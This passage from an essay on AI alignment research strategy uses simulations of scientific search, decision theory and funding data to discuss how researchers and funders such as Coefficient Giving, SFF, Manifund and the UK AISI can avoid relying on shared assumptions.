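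Credit for apparent progress might still favour new topics, since the first paper on a topic can get more attention than the fiftieth, but a paper can be new without relying on a new assumption. For example, a researcher can get credit for an original way of reading a network's internal activity, but the field is just as exposed to the risk that this activity doesn't reveal deception. Researchers also risk their reputations if they are wrong alone. Kitcher thought scientists might be motivated by the hope of being remembered as early champions of the winning theory. In alignment, that recognition could come long after a researcher has had to find their next job.

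### Followers and mavericks

In the models described so far, researchers choose from a short list of approaches. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) simulates scientists who have to discover the good approaches. It represents a research topic as a 101 by 101 grid. Each square is an approach, similar approaches are next to each other, and two hills mark where the important results are. The scientists start on flat ground and can see only nearby squares.

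Weisberg and Muldoon compared three ways of searching. "Controls" ignore everyone else and try to walk uphill. "Followers" move to the best neighbouring square that someone has already visited. "Mavericks" prefer unvisited squares, and turn back if they start going downhill.

Ten controls found both peaks in 95 of 100 simulations, after an average of 6,075 rounds. Ten mavericks found both 99% of the time, in an average of 80 rounds. Ten followers never found both, and even 200 followers did so only 12% of the time. Followers who started far from the hills often circled along each other's trails.

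Mavericks also seemed to help followers. A group of 400 followers explored 17% of the squares with important results, and adding ten mavericks raised this to 28%. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that a mixture of the two is the best division of labour. They reasoned that mavericks probably cost more because they can't borrow other people's techniques and equipment, but they didn't include these costs in the simulation.

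Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, objects that the simulation supports a different conclusion. When the total number of scientists stays the same, the group does better with every follower it replaces with a maverick, so the best group has no followers. She also thinks the followers are unrealistic. They spend much of their time repeating other scientists' work, which has no value in the model, whereas real scientists who follow a pioneer usually do something new with the idea, as John Hicks did with Keynes's *General Theory*. Scientists in the simulation can also move only one square at a time, which makes them extremely short-sighted.

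In Thoma's model, which lacks these features, a mixture of explorers and people who develop existing ideas did do better, but only if scientists could change topic fairly easily and knew enough about work unlike their own. The more flexible and informed they were, the more the mixture helped. If the same is true of alignment, researchers who read only about their own approach, or can't easily leave it, will get little benefit from having a few explorers in the field.

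In *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor* (2015), Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson reject both of Weisberg and Muldoon's conclusions. They argue that deliberately seeking new approaches need not be the best strategy, and that errors led Weisberg and Muldoon to think they had shown that mixing strategies helps. They also doubt that learning from others helps much when a problem is complex. *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (2018) replicated the original results in another programming language but found that small changes to the rules the simulated scientists follow could matter a great deal.

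An alignment researcher can't decide from these simulations whether to be a maverick. Maximising marginal contribution also differs from seeking novelty. A maverick avoids an approach because someone has tried it, but the third researcher on a promising approach may add far more than the first on a hopeless one. New approaches do provide information that others can use. As a very rough rule, 80,000 Hours suggests that a community should spend 5–30% of its resources on gathering information, including trying new approaches. In an alignment field of 600 people, that would be 30 to 180 people.

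### Wanting to make a difference oneself

People who want to do good often ask how much difference they will make. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes wanting to make a difference from wanting the world to be better. For a risk-neutral person, both motives favor the same option, because the one that makes the largest expected difference also leads to the best expected outcome. The motives can favor different options when someone is cautious about their own contribution.

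Suppose a popular assumption is equally likely to be true or false. If it is true, other researchers will do 2 units of good, and if it is false, they will do none. A researcher can choose between two projects.

| Project | Adds if the assumption is true | Adds if it is false | Total good done by everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 4 | 6 or 4 |
| Y | 2 | 7 | 4 or 7 |

Project Y is better for the world, however risk-averse you are about the total. Both projects have a 50% chance of leading to a total of 4, but Y otherwise leads to 7 and X to only 6. Y therefore *stochastically dominates* X, meaning that it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given total and a better chance of reaching some. Yet a researcher who wants to be sure of making a good-sized difference may prefer X, which is certain to add 4, to Y, which is equally likely to add 2 or 7. Greaves and colleagues show that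 combining risk aversion with a focus on the difference one makes oneself can lead people to choose dominated options like X.

They also show that it can lead to "a strong form of collective defeat", in which people who all want to do good together bring about a worse result. For example, two researchers might face two equally likely assumptions, exactly one of which is true. Each can take a safe project that does 10 units of good, or they can bet on different assumptions, where the bet on the true one does 22 units and the other does none. If both bet, one of them is certain to win, so the total is 22. If both play safe, the total is 20. But each bet on its own has only an even chance of winning, so two researchers who dislike that risk will both play safe, and the world will certainly be worse off.

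Todd's readers who want to feel confident of having done "some" good have a reason to avoid long shots. This applies especially to projects that would protect the field if the popular assumption turned out to be false, because they may have no effect if it is true.

Another version of the desire, wanting to be on a team that solves alignment, pulls researchers into the crowd. In the example of the 100 researchers, someone with this desire has a 2% chance of fulfilling it on the popular project and a 0.5% chance on the unrelated one. They will prefer the popular project even though joining it makes almost no difference to whether anyone solves alignment. Sometimes, too, a researcher can do the most good by letting somebody else do the work. 80,000 Hours suggests that people who find a great opportunity should consider giving it to someone better placed to take it. A researcher with an idea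 for a neglected approach, but little talent for it, might help the field most by persuading a better-qualified colleague to take it on.

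## What can funders do that individual researchers cannot?

A better-qualified colleague can take on a neglected approach only if somebody pays for the work. A funder can also support many approaches at once, whereas a researcher has only one career. For example, a grantmaker with $20 million can give $1 million to each of twenty approaches. If each approach has an independent 5% chance of success, any one team will probably fail, but the grantmaker has a 64% chance of funding at least one success.

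Funders also learn earlier what everyone is planning. Researchers may not notice that a topic is crowded until the papers come out, but grantmakers read the proposals before the work starts. Luke Muehlhauser, who works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, adds in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that grantmakers get private information about the groups they support and about what earlier grants achieved. If forty proposals in one round all assume that models will reveal their reasoning, a funder can see this in time to fund something else.

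Funders can also compensate researchers for choosing an unpopular project. In the simple version of Dasgupta and Maskin's problem, Team A copied its rival because the unrelated project would have lowered its expected prize from 0.20 to 0.16. A funder who paid Team A a little over 0.04 to take the unrelated project would raise the chance of a discovery by 12 percentage points. If the discovery is worth at least as much to the world as the prize is to the winner, the expected benefit is at least about three times the payment. In alignment, the payment would have to come in advance, for example as five years' guaranteed salary, because it may be a long time before anyone can confirm a success. The drawback is that the guarantee would also protect researchers who fail because they didn't work hard.

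A funder can hire a whole team at once, which solves the problem of the ten chemists who would achieve nothing unless they all left crystallography together. It can also keep a small team going while its approach is out of favour, so somebody still has the tools and experience if the popular assumption fails. This is cheap for a large funder. A team of five costing $1 million a year would take less than a thousandth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

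Some evidence from outside alignment supports giving funders the job of diversifying research. The United States government paid for parallel attempts to produce fissionable material for the atomic bomb, which no individual physicist could have arranged. But Myers's findings on American medical research suggest that funders can't easily pay established researchers to change direction, so they may get more variety for their money by supporting newcomers.

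### How concentrated is the money?

*AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for applicants and donors, lists eleven philanthropic funders. Many of its figures are best guesses, and some money may appear twice where one funder gives to another.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
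| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Five smaller funders together | about $20 million | at least $30 million |

Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the listed funding in 2025 and would supply about 56% in 2026. By the formula economists use to measure market concentration, the field had the equivalent of fewer than two equal-sized funders in 2025 and would have between two and three in 2026. The change depends heavily on the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that the foundation pledged to grant $1 billion over a year, but that sum covers all its causes, and the $250 million for AI safety is the bulletin's estimate.

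Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its commitments to technical safety, security and field-building at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. These totals cover much more than alignment research. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* counted only about $12 million for technical alignment and oversight in 2024. (Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, a news outlet.) A few large grants can quickly change how much money goes to alignment. Coefficient Giving has since approved $160 million for one alignment group, Resolution, about thirteen times Transformer's figure for all of 2024.

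The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, the main government programme in this area. It has £27 million, so Resolution's grant alone is more than four times as large. Some of the £27 million is private money, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

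AI companies also fund alignment research by employing researchers, but they don't seem to publish comparable totals. Arb Research estimates that over 500 people work on iterative alignment, mostly at AI companies. If each cost $500,000 a year, a made-up figure, the companies would be spending about $250 million on that area alone, more than any philanthropic funder except Coefficient Giving in 2025. Coefficient Giving's share of all alignment spending is therefore lower than its share of grants, but independent researchers can't apply for the money companies spend on staff.

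### When a funder's beliefs become the shared assumption

A funder can spread money over twenty approaches and still choose all twenty by the same reasoning. If that reasoning is wrong, the projects may fail together even though their methods have nothing in common.

In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving says that much of the field's philanthropy comes from it and Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of its money, and asks other funders to correct its blind spots. As an example, it says it was slow to act after advances in AI had made technical safety research more productive, while a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), was already making grants in the area.

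Coefficient Giving also directs money from donors other than Good Ventures. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that this came to over $200 million in 2025, across all causes. This gives a field more varied sources of money, but Coefficient Giving's judgement still decides where that money goes.

Applicants also adjust to a funder's judgement. Jack Lewars, who advises major donors, writes in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* that he has been in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. If applicants drop the ideas they expect it to dislike, its grantmakers will receive many good proposals that fit their views and few that don't. The grantmakers could easily mistake this for independent agreement.

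A change in how Coefficient Giving finds projects to fund could add to the effect. Muehlhauser explains that as his colleagues came to expect powerful AI sooner, they spent more effort finding gaps themselves and recruiting people to fill them. To free up staff, they closed an open call for AI governance proposals in January 2026. The change makes sense because nobody had sent in good applications for many of the gaps. But grantmakers can't commission work on a possibility they haven't thought of, and an open call lets outsiders suggest one.

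The largest grant shows how hard it is to judge from outside whether research bets are likely to fail together. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the group will pursue a portfolio of research areas and count evidence of why alignment is hard as a useful result. The group also plans to automate much of its theoretical and experimental work. Its research areas may be quite different from one another, but the plan relies on AI being able to help with alignment research, and much of the field already relies on this too. Coefficient Giving is initially Resolution's only funder.

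A large funder can still build some disagreement into its own organisation. Coefficient Giving has one team that plans for transformative AI within a few years, while its other teams hedge across different dates. It has also simplified approvals, so a typical grant now needs the active agreement of only one person besides its main investigator. If each person independently has a 60% chance of approving a good but unusual proposal, the proposal has a 13% chance of passing when four people must agree and a 36% chance when two must agree. The change also makes it easier for bad grants to pass.

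### Several independent grantmakers

Lewars thinks the better remedy is several large funders in separate organisations. He would rather have two Coefficient Givings than one twice as big, and his test of over-concentration is whether anyone else could take over as a grantee's main funder. (He discloses a conflict of interest, since he runs an advisory firm and a small fund that could gain from his advice.)

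Suppose one funder has a 40% chance of accepting a good but unusual proposal. With three funders who judge independently, the chance that at least one accepts is

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%

But Lewars notes that new funders may hire from the same small group of people. If the three funders all reach the same verdict half the time and judge independently the other half, the chance falls to about 59%. This is still better than 40%, but about half the benefit is lost.

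Having several independent funders raises the risk that someone funds a harmful project, and some AI research could be harmful. Lewars calls this a version of the unilateralist's curse, because when any funder can act alone, the most optimistic one decides whether a project gets funded. If each funder has a 5% chance of mistakenly backing a harmful project, the chance that at least one backs it is 14% with three independent funders and 54% with fifteen. Lewars expects there to be fewer than fifteen large funders and suggests that they share their assessments with each other.

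They could also agree that a risky project needs support from two of the three. That would cut the chance of funding the harmful project to 0.7%. But if they applied the rule to everything, the good but unusual proposal would have only a 35% chance of funding, which is worse than with a single funder. It therefore makes sense to require a second opinion only where a project might do serious damage, and to let any one funder back a project that would at worst waste money.

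Alignment already has some smaller independent funders. SFF, which Jaan Tallinn finances, hires temporary grantmakers who study applicants for a month or two. It recommended grants to 89 organisations in 2025, and about 86% of the money went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gives $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* argues that the field needs someone to evaluate early-stage researchers outside major institutions, and reports that proposed alternatives often fail quickly. LTFF is in a transitional period and may pay late.

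Nobody has compared what these funders' grants achieved with what a single funder would have achieved. The best evidence is a few cases where a small funder moved first, such as AISTOF's technical grants.

### Calls, regranting, lotteries and reserved money

Broad calls for proposals reach people grantmakers don't know. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the Alignment Project received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries in its first round. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients can also get computing power and advice.

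It announced the awards in February 2026, so it's too early to judge the research. The call attracted people from many disciplines, but they may still share assumptions. One project, by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, uses an unusual method to make the training of neural networks more predictable, but it would be of little use if powerful AI didn't come from training neural networks. Another project supports Scientist AI, which doesn't assume that developers can give a goal-directed model good goals.

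The wording of a funding call also matters. Coefficient Giving drew up a list of research areas with its technical advisers for a 2025 call on technical safety worth about $40 million. Such a list helps newcomers find useful problems, but applicants can also see from it what the funder already believes.

*Regranting* gives budgets to people who each make grants on their own judgement. *Regranting in 2026*, by the charitable funding platform Manifund, reports that 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025. Manifund argues that each person knows of a few good opportunities that others don't, so many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000.

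Manifund's best example is Timaeus, which began as a six-month project on how structure develops inside a network during training. Timaeus got its first $143,000 from four regrantors in August 2023 and merged into Resolution in 2026. In *When you donate can matter more than where*, Manifund treats the grant as an investment in a startup. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million, which is 53 times what Timaeus raised in 2023. On that basis, the first $143,000 is now worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund's regrantors have given away in total.

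Manifund's example is evidence that regrantors can find promising people early, though Manifund picked it because it went well. The calculation is a badly flawed measure of variety because it values a grant by how much money the project later attracts, and here that money came from Coefficient Giving. A regrantor who backed a correct idea that Coefficient Giving rejected would score nothing. Manifund also writes that many of its best regrantors have worked at AI companies, so they may share those companies' assumptions.

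In 2017, Krakovna suggested a lottery among proposals that pass a quality check. She offered it as an interesting idea and had no results to report. A lottery might fit a programme like the Alignment Project, where AISI could have drawn 60 winners from its shortlist of 101.

A lottery prevents reviewers from favouring familiar assumptions in the final choice. Suppose that 100 proposals pass the check, 20 of them reject the popular assumption, and the funder can award 20 grants. Reviewers who all accept the assumption might fund none of the unusual proposals. A lottery would fund four on average, with less than a 1% chance of funding none. But if only two of the 100 are unusual, because applicants guessed what the funder wanted, the lottery has a 64% chance of missing both. A lottery also ignores whatever reviewers know about which good proposals are better.

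A funder could instead reserve some money for work that would still be useful if a particular assumption were false. If it reserved five of the 20 grants, it would fund five unusual proposals, provided there were five good ones. Even a small reserve could help a lot. In the example of the 100 chemists, moving ten to the neglected method produced about half the possible gain.

Grantmakers will find it hard to decide which projects count as hedges against a shared assumption. They have to name the assumption, which is impossible if nobody has noticed it, and applicants may describe ordinary work as a hedge. Asking "Would this project still work if language models turned out to be a dead end?" is a better test than asking whether the topic is new. Coefficient Giving's team for short timelines already does something like this for assumptions about when powerful AI will arrive, and a funder could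 do the same for assumptions about what kind of AI it will be.

These methods can make up for one another's weaknesses. Reserved money guards against errors in the assumptions a funder knows it is making, while open calls and regrantors have some chance of finding the assumptions it hasn't noticed. A lottery is most useful at the end of a broad call, when reviewers can tell good proposals from bad ones but cannot reliably rank the good ones.

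### The small donor's problem

A donor with $100,000 has to choose between the project they think is best and one that the largest funder neglects. The better choice depends on how the largest funder responds.

Suppose a donor thinks each dollar does 10 units of good at a popular project and 6 at a neglected one. A large funder supports the popular project and would spend any spare money on something the donor values at 5 units per dollar.

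| What the donor does | How the large funder responds | Good done per dollar donated |
|---|---|---|
| Gives to the popular project | Changes nothing | 10 |
| Gives to the popular project | Gives that project a dollar less | 5 |
| Gives to the popular project | Matches the donation | 15 |
| Gives to the neglected project | Changes nothing | 6 |

If the large funder would have filled the gap anyway, the donor is in effect paying for the funder's next grant. The donor should still choose the popular project unless the chance of this is above 80% and there is no chance of a match. The neglected project's 6 units should already include its value as a hedge. A donor who counts only its lower chance of success will give to the popular project too often.

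Coefficient Giving says that many of its best grantees want only a minority of their money from any one source, so a dollar from someone else can lead Good Ventures to give about a dollar more. Muehlhauser lists other reasons why a good organisation may still have a funding gap. It may have become able to use more money since its last grant, or be waiting for a grantmaker to have time. A large grant that outsiders haven't heard about may also have already filled the gap.

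Funders who all want a project to go ahead sometimes wait for one another to pay for it, each hoping to save its own money. Manifund calls this "funder chicken". The project may then start months late or not at all.

A commenter on Manifund's post proposes repaying small funders out of later, larger grants. A small funder might give a project $50,000 quickly, and if Coefficient Giving later granted it $500,000, $50,000 of that would go back to the small funder. The small funder would then have no reason to avoid projects that Coefficient Giving is likely to support. Manifund notes that SFF already has a similar arrangement.

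If a large funder repays small funders for grants it later adopts, projects start faster, but small funders are rewarded for agreeing with the large one. Suppose a small funder has $1 million for grants of $50,000 and reuses whatever is repaid. If half of its grants are repaid, it can eventually make 40. If it chooses unusual projects and only one in ten is repaid, it can make about 22. To encourage variety, somebody would also have to refill the budgets of small funders whose choices the large funder never adopts.

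Coefficient Giving estimates that, across AI safety as a whole, it can usually recommend opportunities to outside donors that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' next grant. Some of the difference comes from groups that Good Ventures chooses not to support, such as certain conservative policy organisations. Donors who follow this advice can fill gaps that Coefficient Giving sees but Good Ventures won't fill, though they need advice from someone who disagrees with Coefficient Giving to correct its mistakes.

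### Training programmes and AI companies

Grants go mostly to people who already have a project in mind, and many of them found that project during training. MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, reports that 80% of its alumni work in AI safety and security. If its trainees adopted their mentors' assumptions, each round would enlarge the field but leave researchers divided among approaches much as they are now.

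In *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, Ryan Kidd of MATS (2023) called for more parallel research on "agendas with decorrelated failure modes". He thought the field lacked "research leads", people who can work out their own threat model and theory of change and adapt when AI changes. An additional lead can start a different project, whereas an additional engineer speeds up an existing one. To train leads, Kidd recommended mentoring because it passes on knowledge that experts haven't written down. He told trainees to "download, but don't defer", and pointed out that MATS participants had published useful criticisms of their mentors' agendas.

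Three months later, Kidd was one of the four regrantors who gave Timaeus its first money. This was close to what his memo had asked for, since it helped a new group start on a little-studied question. Later events matched the memo less closely, because Kidd had argued that alignment organisations should stay small to avoid diluting their vision, and Timaeus is now part of the group with the largest AI safety grant Coefficient Giving has ever made.

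Training and funding have also become more closely connected. Coefficient Giving supports MATS, and MATS's page *Coefficient Giving* describes a training stream in which the funder's grantmakers mentor trainees, who assess proposals and help write future calls for proposals. The field needs more grantmakers, and Muehlhauser expects a new one at Coefficient Giving to direct over $30 million in the first year. But if these trainees later join other funders, those funders' decisions may become less independent. Nobody has compared the assumptions behind trainees' projects with those of their mentors, so it is unknown whether the field's failure modes are less correlated than in 2023.

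AI companies steer people more directly, because they can offer high salaries, large amounts of computing power and access to unreleased models. They prefer methods that they can add to their current systems. They are good places to improve those methods, but a company is unlikely to pay for research that prepares for the possibility that its own type of AI is a dead end.

Philanthropic funders can counter this only if they can afford to compete on pay. Resolution says it will pay well above what nonprofits and universities normally do, without matching the shares that leading AI companies give their staff. Much of the new philanthropic money may come from those companies. Lewars expects donors from Anthropic, in addition to the OpenAI Foundation, to contribute to a possible windfall of over $37 billion. These donors could make the field far less dependent on Good Ventures. But if most of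 them share AI companies' beliefs about alignment, the field will still depend on a shared assumption, though a different one.

### Which failures can each correct?

Researchers acting alone can't pursue an approach that needs fifty people and a lot of computing power. They can't protect one another from years without pay or keep a team together when its grant ends. They can also do little about concentrated funding, since an applicant who objects to the largest funder's assumptions has few other places to apply. Only funders and their donors can correct these failures.

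Funders in turn depend on researchers for ideas and information. If a researcher suppresses an unusual idea to please a grantmaker, no funder can support it. Grantmakers also can't reliably tell which assumptions a technical project depends on. A funder might divide its money between two approaches with different names, not knowing that both fail if the same claim is false. When the chemists in the example were divided between two methods that shared an assumption, their chance of success fell slightly. The people who work on an approach every day are the most likely to notice a shared assumption.

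Applicants have a reason to hide that a proposal rests on the same doubtful claim as fifty others, because admitting it makes them less likely to get money. Funders can make it easier to be honest by asking every applicant what result would show that their main assumption is false, and by paying someone to look for that result. In the earlier example, discovering a false assumption halfway through helped the field as much as dividing its researchers from the start. The people best qualified to discover this are often those whose project it would end, and they are more likely to look if a funder has promised to pay them while they start something else.
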